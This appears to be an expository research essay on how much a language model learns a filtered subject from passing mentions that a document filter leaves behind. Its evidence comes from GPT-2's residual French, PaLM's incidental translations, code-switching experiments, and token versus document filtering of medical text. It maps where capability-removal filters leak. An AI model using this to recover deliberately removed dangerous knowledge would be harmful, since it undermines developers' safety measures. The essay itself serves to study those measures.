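# Can a language model learn a filtered subject from passing mentions?

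## What a document filter leaves behind

Large language models learn from text, most of it from the web. A developer who does not want a model to know a subject can try to remove that subject from the text before training, a method called data filtering. For example, in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents on biology related to bioweapons and trained models on the rest.

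Most such filters remove whole documents about the subject and keep all the others. But people also mention viruses in cookbooks, chess in novels and French phrases in English travel writing, and those sentences remain because the documents they appear in are about something else. How well a document filter works depends partly on how much a model learns from these passing mentions, compared with what it would have learned from documents about the subject.

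### How a sentence teaches a model

Training software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model receives the tokens so far and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The software then looks up the token that did come next and computes a penalty, the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.02, the loss is 3.9. At 0.5 it is 0.7. An algorithm then nudges the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in the direction that makes the right token more probable. Over a text of N tokens, training pushes down the average

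$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

This formula has no term for the document's topic. If a footballer's biography mentions that Ouagadougou is the capital of Burkina Faso, the model gets a training signal about African capitals, just as it would from an atlas.

The surrounding text does affect the size of the training signal. An article about Ouagadougou repeats the name many times, and after the first few the model can predict it by copying from earlier in the page, so the loss is small and the weights hardly change. In the biography the name may appear only once, with little before it to copy from, so the model can predict it well only if its weights already store the fact. A passing mention is therefore not obviously a weaker training signal, per token, than a mention in an article about the city.

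### The terms, on one passage

Suppose a developer wants a model to know nothing of beekeeping. Beekeeping is then the *filtered subject*. A page from a manual on inspecting hives is a *dedicated document*, one mainly about the filtered subject. Now take this invented line from a travel diary:

> We reached the farm at dusk. Her brother was still **smoking the hives to calm the bees**, so we ate without him.

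The words in bold are an *incidental mention*, a short reference to the filtered subject in a document about something else. The method determines what happens to them.

| Method | What the model receives | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | The whole line | Every token |
| Document filter | The whole line, since the diary is about travel | Every token |
| Token filter, with removal | "Her brother was still ▢▢▢▢▢▢▢, so we ate without him" | Every token except the blanks |
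| Token filter, with loss masking | The whole line | Every token except those in bold |

A *document filter* keeps or drops whole documents. It would keep the whole diary, and would drop the manual page if it recognised it. A *token filter* removes individual words or word pieces and keeps the rest of the document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, built one for medical text and tried it in both of the forms in the table. Under *loss masking*, the token stays visible as context, but the model isn't trained to predict it. This keeps the sentence coherent, but the bold words still help the model predict "so we ate without him". Rathi and Radford point out that the model may therefore form useful internal representations of words it never learns to produce.

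The *unfiltered model* is the comparison model, which researchers train in the same way on text from which they have removed nothing.

### An invented corpus

The *residual* is all the text on the filtered subject that remains after filtering. It consists of the dedicated documents that the filter missed and the incidental mentions. It is easy to guess wrong about which part is bigger, so it helps to do the arithmetic. The numbers that follow are invented.

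A corpus has one billion documents of 1,000 tokens each. One document in a thousand is dedicated to beekeeping, for a total of a million documents and a billion tokens. Of the other documents, 2% contain one 20-token mention of beekeeping, which adds about 20 million mentions, or 400 million tokens. The developer runs a document filter that catches 95% of the dedicated documents.

| Text on beekeeping | Before filtering | After filtering |
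|---|---|---|
| Dedicated documents | 1,000 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
| Incidental mentions | 400 million tokens | 400 million tokens |
| Total | 1,400 million tokens | 450 million tokens |

Mentions made up 29% of the text on beekeeping before filtering and make up 89% of it afterwards. The *residual share*, written f, is the fraction of the subject's original training signal that remains. Counted in tokens, f is 450 million out of 1,400 million, or 32%. A better document filter would lower f only slightly. Catching 99% of the dedicated documents would bring it down to 29%, and catching all of them would still leave it at 29% after rounding, because a document filter can't remove the 400 million tokens of mentions.

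These results depend on the 2% figure. If only one document in a thousand mentioned beekeeping, the mentions would total 20 million tokens, the missed documents would contain more tokens than that, and f would be about 7%.

Real corpora suggest which numbers are reasonable. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) marked a web corpus for three subjects and found that Chinese made up 0.15% of the text, the programming language Rust 0.22% and astronomy 0.53%, so one part in a thousand is slightly low for a subject of that kind. A catch rate of 95% is not too high either, since the keyword list that O'Brien and colleagues used caught about 98% of the relevant documents in their labelled test sets. Any document with fewer than two of the listed terms passed without further inspection, as about 92% of their pretraining documents did.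 A page with a single passing mention of a listed virus would be among them.

The share of documents with a mention is harder to estimate. Rathi and Radford ran their token classifier over educational web text and found no medical tokens in about 23% of documents. In 37%, more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. The remaining 40% or so contained some medical tokens, but no more than a tenth. That is far above the invented 2%, but medicine is a broad subject that comes up often in educational pages. The classifier also disagreed with its reference labels on roughly one token in nine, so many of these apparent mentions may be classifier errors. For a narrow subject in ordinary web text, the share could easily be a hundred times lower.

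### Mentions compared with dedicated text

Counting tokens gives a token in the diary the same weight as one in the manual, but there are several reasons to doubt that a model learns the same amount from each.

The most obvious difference between a manual and a diary is detail. A manual covers the whole inspection, including when to open the hive, how to find the queen, and what a diseased brood looks like. The diarist had no reason to record any of this. The diarist also takes things for granted. The line about the brother makes sense only to a reader who already knows that bees live in hives and that someone is about to disturb them, and it doesn't explain why smoke calms bees. A model trained on enough such lines would probably learn to associate smoke with hives and calm, but it is less clear that it would learn why smoke works or what to do when it fails.

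Passing mentions also tend to repeat the same few facts about a subject. The 400 million tokens in the example might say many thousands of times each that bees sting, make honey and have a queen, but perhaps never give the right dose of a treatment for mites. Once the model predicts a popular fact well, another copy adds almost nothing. So the residual share can be 32% when measured in tokens but far smaller when measured in distinct facts.

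But passing mentions are more varied. Beekeeping manuals all explain how to smoke a hive in much the same words and order. Mentions of it turn up in diaries, crime novels, insurance claims and obituaries, so the model has to predict the fact from different cues each time. A fact learned this way may plausibly be easier to recall when a question is phrased in an unfamiliar way.

Researchers differ on how much passing mentions matter. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific and engineering knowledge "arises only from a small subset of training documents", which would make mentions a minor worry for the kind of knowledge they wanted to remove. Rathi and Radford read earlier work as suggesting that models can learn capabilities effectively from short runs of tokens inside documents about other things, which was part of their case for filtering tokens. These views are partly compatible,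 since a model could learn a subject's popular facts from mentions and still lack the precise ones. The same filter would then appear to fail on a test of easy questions and succeed on a test of hard ones.

### Three routes to leftover knowledge

When a model answers a beekeeping question correctly even though documents about beekeeping were filtered out of its training data, it may have learned the answer from a passing mention in another document, such as a remark that smoke calms bees.

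The model may instead have learned about beekeeping from manuals the filter missed, perhaps one in twenty. Even small leaks can matter. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to keep it from learning Spanish. They varied the share of Spanish stories that escaped the filter, and the model's error on Spanish fell quickly once even a few got through. These were whole stories, so the result is evidence about missed documents but doesn't show what effect scattered Spanish phrases would have had.

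The remaining route is inference from text that never mentions the subject. A model trained on no text about beekeeping can still learn that bees sting, and that people who handle stinging or biting animals wear gloves and a veil. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that some text improves a capability without containing any of the knowledge their classifier looks for.

Chess lets researchers study inference separately from leftover examples, because software can verify that no example of a skill remains in the training data. Marosi and Antal trained models only on games in which neither king is ever in check (under attack), then tested them on positions with a check. Among the legal replies, the models' first choice matched the human player's move in 65 to 68% of cases, compared with 68 to 71% for models trained on ordinary games and 29% for picking a legal reply at random. But the filtered models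 had not learned that a player in check must deal with it. They put only about half of their probability on legal moves, against 85 to 91% for the ordinary models. Marosi and Antal use the term "corpus support" for what the rest of the training data contributes to a filtered skill.

Whether a model learned about a filtered subject from a mention or by inference depends partly on how the developer defines the subject. Rathi and Radford counted disease and virology as medicine but not public health or epidemiology, so a page on how an epidemic spread through a city stayed in the corpus by design. A model that learns about infection from that page could be described either way.

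### Telling the routes apart

The usual experiment compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one. In a made-up example, the unfiltered model scores 80% on a four-option quiz about beekeeping and the filtered model scores 45%. The 35-point gap measures what the removed documents added beyond what the model learned from the rest of the corpus. The 20 points the filtered model scores above chance reflect leftover knowledge, but the experiment doesn't separate the contributions of passing mentions, documents the filter missed, and inference.

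A filtered model's remaining correct answers may not even reflect knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on a widely used four-option test of biology related to bioweapons. They had to build stricter versions of the test before they could learn much from a low score.

A small gap is ambiguous. Deleting the manuals may barely lower the model's performance on a question because the passing mentions contain the same fact, or because the model can infer the fact.

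Shilov and colleagues compared a filter that removed only the biology articles from Wikipedia with a stricter one that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. When they retrained both models on biology, the strictly filtered model needed 92 million tokens to catch up with the unfiltered model, and the other needed 85 million. The additional articles surely contained mentions of biology, but some were probably mislabeled biology articles, and a model might infer some biology from nearly all of them. The stricter filter removed all of these at once, so this comparison also doesn't show how much the model learned from passing mentions.

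Isolating the effect of scattering requires a *matched comparison*, a test that holds the amount of text on a subject fixed and varies only whether that text is concentrated or scattered. For beekeeping, a researcher could take 50 million tokens from manuals and prepare two training corpora. One would contain the text as 50,000 whole documents, and the other would spread the same sentences, 20 tokens at a time, across 2.5 million documents about other things. The researcher would train a model on each corpus, and a third model on no beekeeping text to measure how well a model can do by inference and lucky guessing alone. The researcher could then compare how much each of the first two models outperforms the third, provided all three have made equal progress on the rest of the text.

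Even this would answer only part of the question, because sentences cut from a manual contain more information about the subject than a diarist's passing mentions. Measuring what a model learns from natural mentions would require another corpus, with the same number of tokens of real passing references, but that corpus would differ from the manual in content as well as arrangement.

Marosi and Antal made a nearly matched comparison in chess. They kept the same share of moves that answer a check in the training signal in two versions, one with some whole games and the other with single moves scattered across all the games. The match is imperfect because the scattered version used loss masking, so the replies that the model wasn't trained to predict stayed in the model's input.

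## Foreign-language fragments in English text: GPT-2 and PaLM

Researchers first encountered the problem of leftover mentions when filtering out foreign languages. A developer who wants an English-only model can remove every page written in another language, but some English pages quote French proverbs or cite German books by their original titles. GPT-2, released in 2019, could still translate a little French even though its developers had removed non-English pages from its training data.

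### GPT-2's French

The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, describes how they built it. (Alec Radford later co-wrote the work on token-level filtering with Rathi.) They collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had voted up, which gave them about 8 million documents and 40 GB of text. They then removed the non-English pages, but they don't describe how.

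To test translation, they gave the model a few English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and its French version, and then a new sentence for it to complete in the same way. They scored the output with BLEU, the usual automatic measure of translation quality. BLEU compares a machine's translation with a human one by counting how many of its word sequences also appear in the human version:

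$$\text{BLEU} = 100\cdot\min\left(1,\,e^{1-r/c}\right)\cdot\left(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\right)^{1/4}$$

p₁ is the share of single words that match, p₂ the share of two-word sequences, and so on up to p₄. The middle factor lowers the score if the machine's text (length c) is shorter than the human text (length r). If 60% of single words, 35% of two-word sequences, 20% of three-word sequences and 10% of four-word sequences match, and the lengths are equal, the score is 25.

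GPT-2 scored 11.5 translating French into English. This beat several systems designed to learn translation without translated examples, though the best such system had reached 33.5. It scored 5 translating English into French, slightly worse than replacing each word with its entry in an automatically built dictionary.

The result surprised Radford and colleagues, who thought they had removed the French. They ran a language detector over the training text and found 10 MB of French, which is 0.025% of the total and about 1/500 of what earlier systems of that kind had used. At six bytes a word, that is roughly 1.7 million words, or 15 to 20 novels.

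It isn't clear how much of the 10 MB of French was incidental mentions. Radford and colleagues print six examples of French inside English text, such as the quotation "Je ne suis pas un imbecile" followed by the English in brackets, but they chose these as illustrations and didn't count how many such passages the data contained. They also don't report whether the detector labelled whole pages or short passages. If it labelled whole pages, the 10 MB would be mostly French pages that the filter missed, and French phrases inside English pages would be additional to it.

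Radford and colleagues attribute the gap between the two directions to the model's strong English. A model that recognises half the words in a French sentence can often guess a fluent English translation, but to write French it has to produce the French words itself. The order of the fragments may also contribute. In five of the six printed examples, the French comes first and the English explains it, so the model gets much more practice at predicting English from French than the reverse.

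Later work suggests that the order of the languages in a sentence pair can matter a great deal. In *Just Go Parallel*, Qorib, Li and Ng (2025) finished training a model on pairs that always put English before Indonesian. It scored 44.2 BLEU translating from English to Indonesian and 0.07 in the other direction. The second score was lower than that of a model trained without any added pairs.

### Foreign text in other English corpora

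Like GPT-2's training text, other English corpora contain foreign-language fragments. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, ran a language classifier over each line of six widely used English corpora, taking a sample of the largest. They estimated that each corpus contained between 300,000 and 406 million foreign tokens. Even the large counts were less than 1% of the text.

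They then read 200 of the flagged lines from each corpus. In OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training text, 175 of the 200 lines were entirely in a foreign language. Only seven were mixed in some way: four combined English with another language, two gave a translation, and one was an English line with foreign names. The other 18 were classifier errors. So most of the foreign text they found was whole lines, which is closer to missed documents than to incidental mentions. But their method favoured whole lines, because a classifier that assigns one language to each line will usually label an English sentence containing three French words as English.

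Blevins and Zettlemoyer tested English models on other languages to see whether the foreign text mattered. One task was to label each word as a noun, verb and so on. RoBERTa's training data contained 0.78% foreign text, and the rank correlation between the amount of a language in that data and the model's accuracy in that language was between 0.51 and 0.67. A language's similarity to English predicted RoBERTa's accuracy less well. The correlation with the amount of text was weaker for BERT and T5, probably because their software replaces many unfamiliar characters with a placeholder.

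These are only correlations. The direct test would be to retrain the models on only English text. Blevins and Zettlemoyer thought this nearly impossible, since classifiers make mistakes and there is too much text for people to check.

### Counting translations in PaLM's training text

Google deliberately included foreign text in the training data for PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights. The company didn't deliberately include translations, but the model could translate anyway. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) looked for translations that had entered the training text by accident. They call this accidental exposure to two languages at once "incidental bilingualism". Filtering out translation as a subject would mean removing these translations but keeping the French pages.

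They searched for English alongside any of 44 other languages, in five steps:

1. They cut the training text at the boundaries between documents. Each piece, which they call an instance, is a document or part of one, up to 2,048 tokens long.
2. They ran a tagger that assigns a language to every token.
3. They marked an instance as bilingual if it had at least ten English tokens in a row and at least five in a row in another language. The bar for English was higher because the tagger applies that label too often.
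4. They split the bilingual instances into sentences and turned each sentence into a vector (a list of numbers), using software that gives similar vectors to sentences with the same meaning, whatever their language.
5. For each sentence in the instance's less common language, they found the closest sentence in the other. They kept the pair as a translation if the two vectors were close enough and the sentences passed some checks, for example that neither was more than twice as long as the other.

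Briakou and colleagues found that 1.4% of instances were bilingual and 0.34% contained at least one translated pair. The pairs totaled more than 30 million, ranging from 6.6 million for French to about 5,000 for Gujarati. They were good enough to learn from. The researchers trained an ordinary translation system on 3.3 million of the French pairs, and it scored 37.3 BLEU, compared with 38.1 for one trained on the same number of pairs from a standard collection.

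These counts are too low because the search misses the shortest fragments. A French phrase of four tokens isn't enough for an instance to be counted as bilingual. The search for translations compares sentences, so it misses a single word with its meaning in brackets.

Briakou and colleagues also read 100 of the instances that the tagger had marked as English and French:

| Relation between the English and the French | Instances |
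|---|---|
| One translates the other | 20 |
| Related in meaning, such as a summary, a paraphrase or a discussion of how to translate something | 20 |
| Unrelated text on the same page | 24 |
| Names or book titles in the original language | 21 |
| A conversation that switches between languages | 10 |
| Tagger errors | 5 |

### Removing the translations

To test whether the accidental translations mattered, Briakou and colleagues trained small versions of PaLM, with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, on about 105 billion tokens each. Of this text, 84.4% was English, 14.1% was in a single other language, 1.0% was bilingual without translations and 0.5% contained translations. They removed one kind of text at a time and replaced it with an equal amount of another. The table gives the average BLEU score for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English, with no examples in the prompt.

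| Training text | 1 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| Translations replaced with other bilingual text | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| All bilingual text replaced with single-language foreign text | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| All foreign text replaced with English | 1.1 | 17.3 |

In the smaller model, documents that happened to contain translations made up 0.5% of the data but accounted for 7.4 of the 12.5 points. Removing the remaining bilingual text, about 1.5% of the data, lowered the score by only another 1.2 points. So a document containing a translation contributed far more than one that merely contained two languages.

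The larger model depended much less on translations. Removing them from its training data lowered its score by 1.8 points, or by 3.0 when the prompt included five sample translations. Removing the rest of the bilingual text lowered the score by 1.5 points with samples in the prompt and made almost no difference without them.

Even with no foreign text that the tools could detect, the larger model scored 17.3. Like GPT-2, it was much better at reading foreign languages than at writing them. With five samples in the prompt, its score for translating out of English into the same four languages was 25.8, against 47.7 for the model trained on everything. (These scores use chrF, a measure that compares sequences of characters.)

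### How could an English-only model translate?

The smaller model trained on the same English text and scored only 1.1, so the larger model must have made better use of whatever that text contained. Briakou and colleagues suggest that larger models learn better from rare or weak signals, but this doesn't establish what the signals were.

One candidate is foreign text that the tagger missed. If one token in a thousand of the "English" text was foreign, the model saw about 100 million foreign tokens. That share is plausible, since Blevins and Zettlemoyer estimated 0.22% for T5's training corpus, which its developers had filtered for English. Briakou and colleagues say they aimed to remove most, but not all, of each kind of text.

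Another is the alphabet. Briakou and colleagues report that the larger model's ability was restricted to languages in Latin script, but their own scores for single languages don't quite fit:

| Language | Script | BLEU into English, 8 billion weights, "English-only" text |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | Latin | 24.6 |
| French | Latin | 23.1 |
| German | Latin | 19.3 |
| Spanish | Latin | 14.3 |
| Italian | Latin | 12.6 |
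| Indonesian | Latin | 9.6 |
| Russian | Cyrillic | 7.4 |
| Chinese | Chinese | 3.5 |
| Vietnamese | Latin | 1.5 |

Shared vocabulary may explain the highest scores better than a shared alphabet does, since Vietnamese uses Latin letters and scored lower than both Russian and Chinese. Portuguese *universidade* and French *université* look like English *university*, but few Vietnamese words resemble their English equivalents. The Portuguese score is no lower than the 24.3 scored by the model trained on everything.

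Similar spelling can't explain much of the Russian score, though. Russian text left in the data after filtering might. PaLM's original training data had about twice as many Russian instances as Vietnamese ones, so a tagger that missed the same share of each would have left about twice as many Russian instances.

*Copy First, Translate Later* (Körner, Matveev and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence that models exploit similar spelling. The team trained a model on nine languages and tested it on single words at 200 points during training. The first words it translated correctly were spelled identically in both languages, so it only had to copy them. It began to translate words with no word pieces in common only after about 11 billion tokens. Copying also caused errors, such as translating German *irrtümlich* (mistaken) into French as *irréparable*. This model had plenty of text in all nine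 languages, so the experiment shows how copying works but not how much of the 17.3 came from it.

The structure that languages share is a more speculative source. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) compared how models that had each trained on a single language internally represent the same sentences in translation. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, sentences and their translations averaged 0.78, against 0.17 for shuffled pairs. A single rotation turned one model's representations into a usable version of another's.

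If a model represents two languages this similarly, a few translated phrases might be enough to align them, and even a small number of incidental mentions could help a lot. But Zhou and colleagues used translated sentences to find the rotation, so they haven't shown that a model can translate without any bilingual text. Their main models were also trained on about 1,000 MB of text in each language, a hundred times the amount of French in GPT-2's training data, and the similarity was weaker in models trained on less.

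The strongest evidence that leftover fragments themselves teach translation comes from single words. Qorib and colleagues trained a model with 1.1 billion weights on mostly English web text, without adding any translations. For each word in a test, they checked whether it ever appeared within 2,048 tokens of its translation in the training text. Among words of similar frequency, the model more often correctly translated those that did. This could partly be because the words people tend to explain, such as names and technical terms, are often easy to translate anyway.

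That model, however, barely translated. It scored 1.5 from Indonesian and 1.3 from Chinese, even though its training text was 0.19% Indonesian and 0.12% Chinese, both several times larger than GPT-2's share of French. The tests differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a good part of GPT-2's score came from the similarity between French and English.

### Does it matter how the languages mix?

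Since 2025, several groups have trained models from scratch to compare kinds of mixed-language text. Qorib and colleagues ran a nearly matched comparison. They spread the same 88 million Indonesian-English or Chinese-English sentence pairs through two copies of an English corpus. In one copy, each sentence stood next to its translation. In the other, they shuffled the English halves of the pairs, so each foreign sentence stood next to a random English one.

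| BLEU with no examples in the prompt | Translation adjacent | Translation elsewhere in the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesian to English | 27.5 | 14.7 |
| English to Indonesian | 22.0 | 2.0 |
| Chinese to English | 7.4 | 4.5 |
| English to Chinese | 12.1 | 1.0 |

The model with shuffled pairs learned to read some Indonesian but not to write it when asked for a translation. Much of the value of a fragment such as "Je ne suis pas un imbecile [I'm not a fool]" therefore probably comes from the translation beside it. Qorib and colleagues ran each version only once, but most of these gaps are too large to be noise.

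Natural web text mixes languages more often without translation than with it. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) combined 60 billion tokens of English with 60 billion of another language, separately for German, Spanish and French. They then removed every document that contained both languages, about 2% of the total. Of these mixed documents, 14% contained translations and another 14% mixed languages by accident, such as a French notice about installing software under an English article. The other 72% mixed languages meaningfully without translating. These include English articles with foreign quotations or terms, which are incidental mentions in the sense used here.

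On average, removing the mixed documents cut BLEU from 22.3 to 9.8. Putting back only the translations raised it to 20.2, and putting back only the meaningful mixing raised it to 12.4. Shao and colleagues conclude that loose mixing contributes minimally. Their results for each language, averaged here over both directions, are less uniform. (The paper's overall averages are slightly lower than its separate scores imply.)

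| Training text | German | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 20.4 | 19.6 | 27.0 |
| No mixed documents | 9.8 | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| Only translations put back | 19.2 | 18.7 | 25.8 |
| Only untranslated mixing put back | 9.8 | 13.7 | 18.1 |

Documents that mixed languages without translating recovered about half of the loss for Spanish, a third for French and none for German. Documents with translations recovered far more, although there were only about a fifth as many of them.

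The models trained without mixed documents still understood the foreign language, and their scores on reasoning tests in German, Spanish and French hardly changed. But when asked to translate into German, the model often repeated the English. It produced German only 44% of the time, compared with 87% for the model trained on everything. When it did write German, it kept the gist but lost details, such as translating "kids" as *Familie*. Shao and colleagues found that its internal representations still matched whole sentences across languages almost as well as before, but matched single words much less well.

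Those models had 60 billion tokens of ordinary foreign text, but a developer who filters out a language wants to know what happens when very little remains. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training*, came closer to that case by training on 60 billion tokens of English and only 600 million of Chinese. (Marosi and Antal's filter on Chinese text, which a later section covers, comes closer still.) When they replaced all documents that mixed the two languages with unmixed ones, the model's perplexity on Chinese Wikipedia rose from 40.5 to 66.0. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss rose by about 0.49 per token.

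Mixing therefore seems to have helped the model learn Chinese here, as well as translation. But about half of the Chinese documents contained some English, often just a name such as "Microsoft", so the researchers had to replace half the Chinese text. Pages without any English probably cover different subjects. A model trained only on those pages would also be bad at predicting the English names in Chinese Wikipedia, and this could account for part of the rise.

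Wang and colleagues also tested each kind of mixing separately and got nearly the reverse of the PaLM result. Sentences that switched language without a translation improved Chinese prediction the most, and sentences with their translation alongside improved it the least. The results are compatible because the tests measure different skills. When Chinese text appears next to its English translation, the model can learn to predict one from the other, which is what translation requires. Without the English, it has to predict the Chinese from its knowledge of the language and the topic.

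The most direct evidence on mentions versus dedicated documents comes from artificially mixed text. Wang and colleagues used translation software and a small language model to put Chinese words and sentences into English documents. Adding 100 million Chinese tokens this way improved the model's answers to Chinese questions at least as much as adding 2 billion tokens of Chinese documents. By that measure, one scattered token helped about as much as twenty tokens in a dedicated document.

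However, the questions tested common sense and school science, which the model could also learn from its 60 billion tokens of English. The fragments may mainly have connected Chinese words to things the model already knew. They were also far cleaner and more systematic than the phrases people leave in English web pages.

Experiments on much smaller models partly support the idea that fragments make such connections. In *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni*, Rooryck, Cai and colleagues (2026) used a language model to insert switches between English, Dutch and Chinese into a corpus of 100 million words. Models trained on the result represented sentences and their translations more similarly, especially across different scripts, and the effect lasted through later training on single-language text. But this kind of mixing doesn't always improve performance on tasks. In *Introducing Code-Switched Contexts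 to Cognitively-Inspired Bilingual Model Training* (2026), it made models better at picking the right translation between English and Dutch, but worse between English and Chinese.

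## Medical text removed by document and by token

The filters in the language experiments removed whole documents. For medicine, Rathi and Radford compared such a filter with one that removes medical words from every document. Only the word-by-word filter removes passing mentions, so the difference between the two should give some idea of how much a model learns from those mentions.

The researchers chose medicine as a stand-in for subjects such as bioweapons because the models they could afford to train were too small to show any dangerous skill. The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights and were trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for educational value. Even the largest model did poorly at medicine when trained on the ordinary version of that collection, so a filter would have had little medical skill to remove.

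Rathi and Radford wanted to remove medicine but keep biology, the subject closest to it, so they measured each model's loss on medical papers from the PubMed archive, biology papers from bioRxiv, and papers on other subjects, such as physics and philosophy.

### Labelling single tokens

A document filter needs one decision per page, but a token filter needs billions of them, and a word like "virus" is medical on one page and about computer security on the next. Collections of labelled documents are easy to find. Labelled tokens are not, so Rathi and Radford produced their own:

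1. They took a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of text. Theirs was an existing one for Google's model Gemma 2 9B.
2. One language model wrote a description of each feature, and another judged whether the description was medical. About 600 features passed.
3. They marked a token as medical if at least two of these features responded to it very strongly (four standard deviations above average).
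4. They then extended each mark to neighbouring tokens that drew any response from a medical feature, and repeated this until nothing changed. That way the whole phrase "insert the catheter" gets the label, and not just "catheter".

Running this procedure over the full corpus would have taken too much compute, so the researchers used it to label 8.2 million tokens, half of them medical, and trained a small classifier to imitate the labels. For the document filter, they trained a similar classifier on a language model's labels for whole documents.

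Each classifier outputs a score, and someone has to decide how high a score counts as medical. Rathi and Radford chose the threshold that gave the highest F1, a measure that combines precision P (the share of removed items that really are medical) with recall R (the share of medical items that the filter removes):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The token classifier reached 0.89 on test pages and the document classifier 0.94.

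The token filter was tried both with loss masking, which leaves the medical tokens visible, and with removal, which replaces each one with a marker meaning "hidden".

### Thirty-fold and 7,000-fold

Loss numbers are hard to interpret on their own, so Rathi and Radford converted them into a *compute slowdown*, which is how many times more training compute a filtered model needs to match an unfiltered one on medical text. They plotted the unfiltered models' medical loss against their training compute on logarithmic axes, which gives nearly a straight line. Then they found the point on that line with the same loss as a filtered model. The slowdown is the filtered model's compute, C_f, divided by the compute at that point, C_b.

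A straight line on such a plot is a power law, in which loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −α. The slowdown then depends on the ratio between the filtered model's loss and the loss of an unfiltered model with the same compute:

$$\frac{C_f}{C_b} = \left(\frac{L_{\text{filtered}}}{L_{\text{unfiltered}}}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

Because α is small, modest differences in loss mean large slowdowns. If α were 0.1, a 10% higher loss would correspond to a 2.6-fold slowdown.

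For the model with 1.8 billion weights, document filtering slowed medical learning about 30-fold, and token removal slowed it more than 7,000-fold. If α is 0.1, those slowdowns would correspond to losses about 41% and 142% higher than the unfiltered model's. On a logarithmic scale, token removal had about 2.6 times the effect of document filtering.

Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, so compute grew with roughly the square of the number of weights. By that rule, the largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model of 330 million weights when trained with document filtering, and about as well as one of 22 million when trained with token removal. But the smallest model in the series had 61 million weights and used roughly a nine-hundredth of the largest one's compute. The figure of 7,000 therefore seems to depend on extending the line well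 past the last measured point, and is better read as "very large" than as a measurement.

### Answers to medical questions

Rathi and Radford also trained their largest models to answer questions. On multiple-choice questions from Indian and American medical exams, models trained with either filter scored near chance. Token filtering lowered scores somewhat more than document filtering did on the American exam and on a set of college-level medical questions. It also slightly lowered scores in biology, but not in other subjects.

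The gap between the filters is much smaller here than in the slowdown figures, partly because a score can't fall much below chance. Once document filtering has reduced a model to guessing, the exam can't measure any further loss of knowledge.

Rathi and Radford had the models write free-form answers to health questions that people commonly type into search engines, and a language model judged the replies. Token filtering reduced correct answers about tenfold compared with the unfiltered model, and relevant or coherent answers about fourfold. Document filtering reduced all of these less. (The paper is inconsistent about the token-filtering figures and elsewhere gives them as up to twentyfold and threefold.) On everyday requests, all the models performed about equally well.

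They print replies to five randomly chosen questions. This table summarises two of them.

| Training text | How do adults get botulism? | How do you tell a cold from Covid? |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | From food contaminated with a bacterium that produces a toxin | A cold starts with a sore throat and runny nose, then a cough, and lasts 7 to 10 days |
| Document filter | From food, but through *Salmonella*, *E. coli* or fungal toxins | A cold occurs below 40°F and Covid below 70°F, though both cause coughing |
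| Token filter, loss masking | From bullying, peer pressure and social media | Both have to do with temperatures below freezing |
| Token filter, removal | From cell division | A cold is a lack of heat |

The model with document filtering still has some popular associations, such as botulism with bad food, and colds and Covid with coughing. When asked how to treat a blood clot in an artery, it correctly suggested blood thinners but also wrongly suggested physical therapy. It lacks specific facts, such as which bacterium causes botulism. The models with token filtering don't seem to have learned even what kind of thing botulism is.

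This is roughly what one would expect if passing mentions teach a model the common associations in a subject but not the details. For example, one of the pages Rathi and Radford use to illustrate their labels is about hydroponic farming and mentions "foodborne illnesses, such as E. coli and salmonella". A model trained on many such sentences, and little else on the subject, might well name *Salmonella* as the cause of botulism. However, five questions is a very small sample, and the model could also have learned these associations from medical documents that the filter missed.

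### How much of the contrast comes from mentions?

There are several reasons not to attribute the whole difference between 30 and 7,000 to passing mentions, starting with what the document filter left behind.

Rathi and Radford's counts allow a rough estimate of the residual share f. The document filter dropped 18% of documents, and about half the tokens in those were medical. If documents are of similar length, the filter removed medical tokens equal to 9% of the corpus. But 37% of documents were more than a tenth medical. Even if these included every dropped document, the other 19% stayed in, and their medical tokens made up at least 1.9% of the corpus. f is then at least 1.9 / (9 + 1.9), or 17%. The true figure could be higher, since many other documents contained smaller amounts of medical text, or lower, since some of the apparent medical tokens are classifier errors.

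Missed medical documents probably make up a small part of this. If the classifier made both kinds of error equally often, an F1 of 0.94 would mean a miss rate of about 6%, so about 1% of the documents in the corpus would be missed medical documents, far fewer than the 19%. But as the Spanish stories of Shilov and colleagues showed, a model can learn a lot from a few whole documents. Also, not everything in the 19% is a passing mention, since a page that is a quarter medical may contain several paragraphs of medicine.

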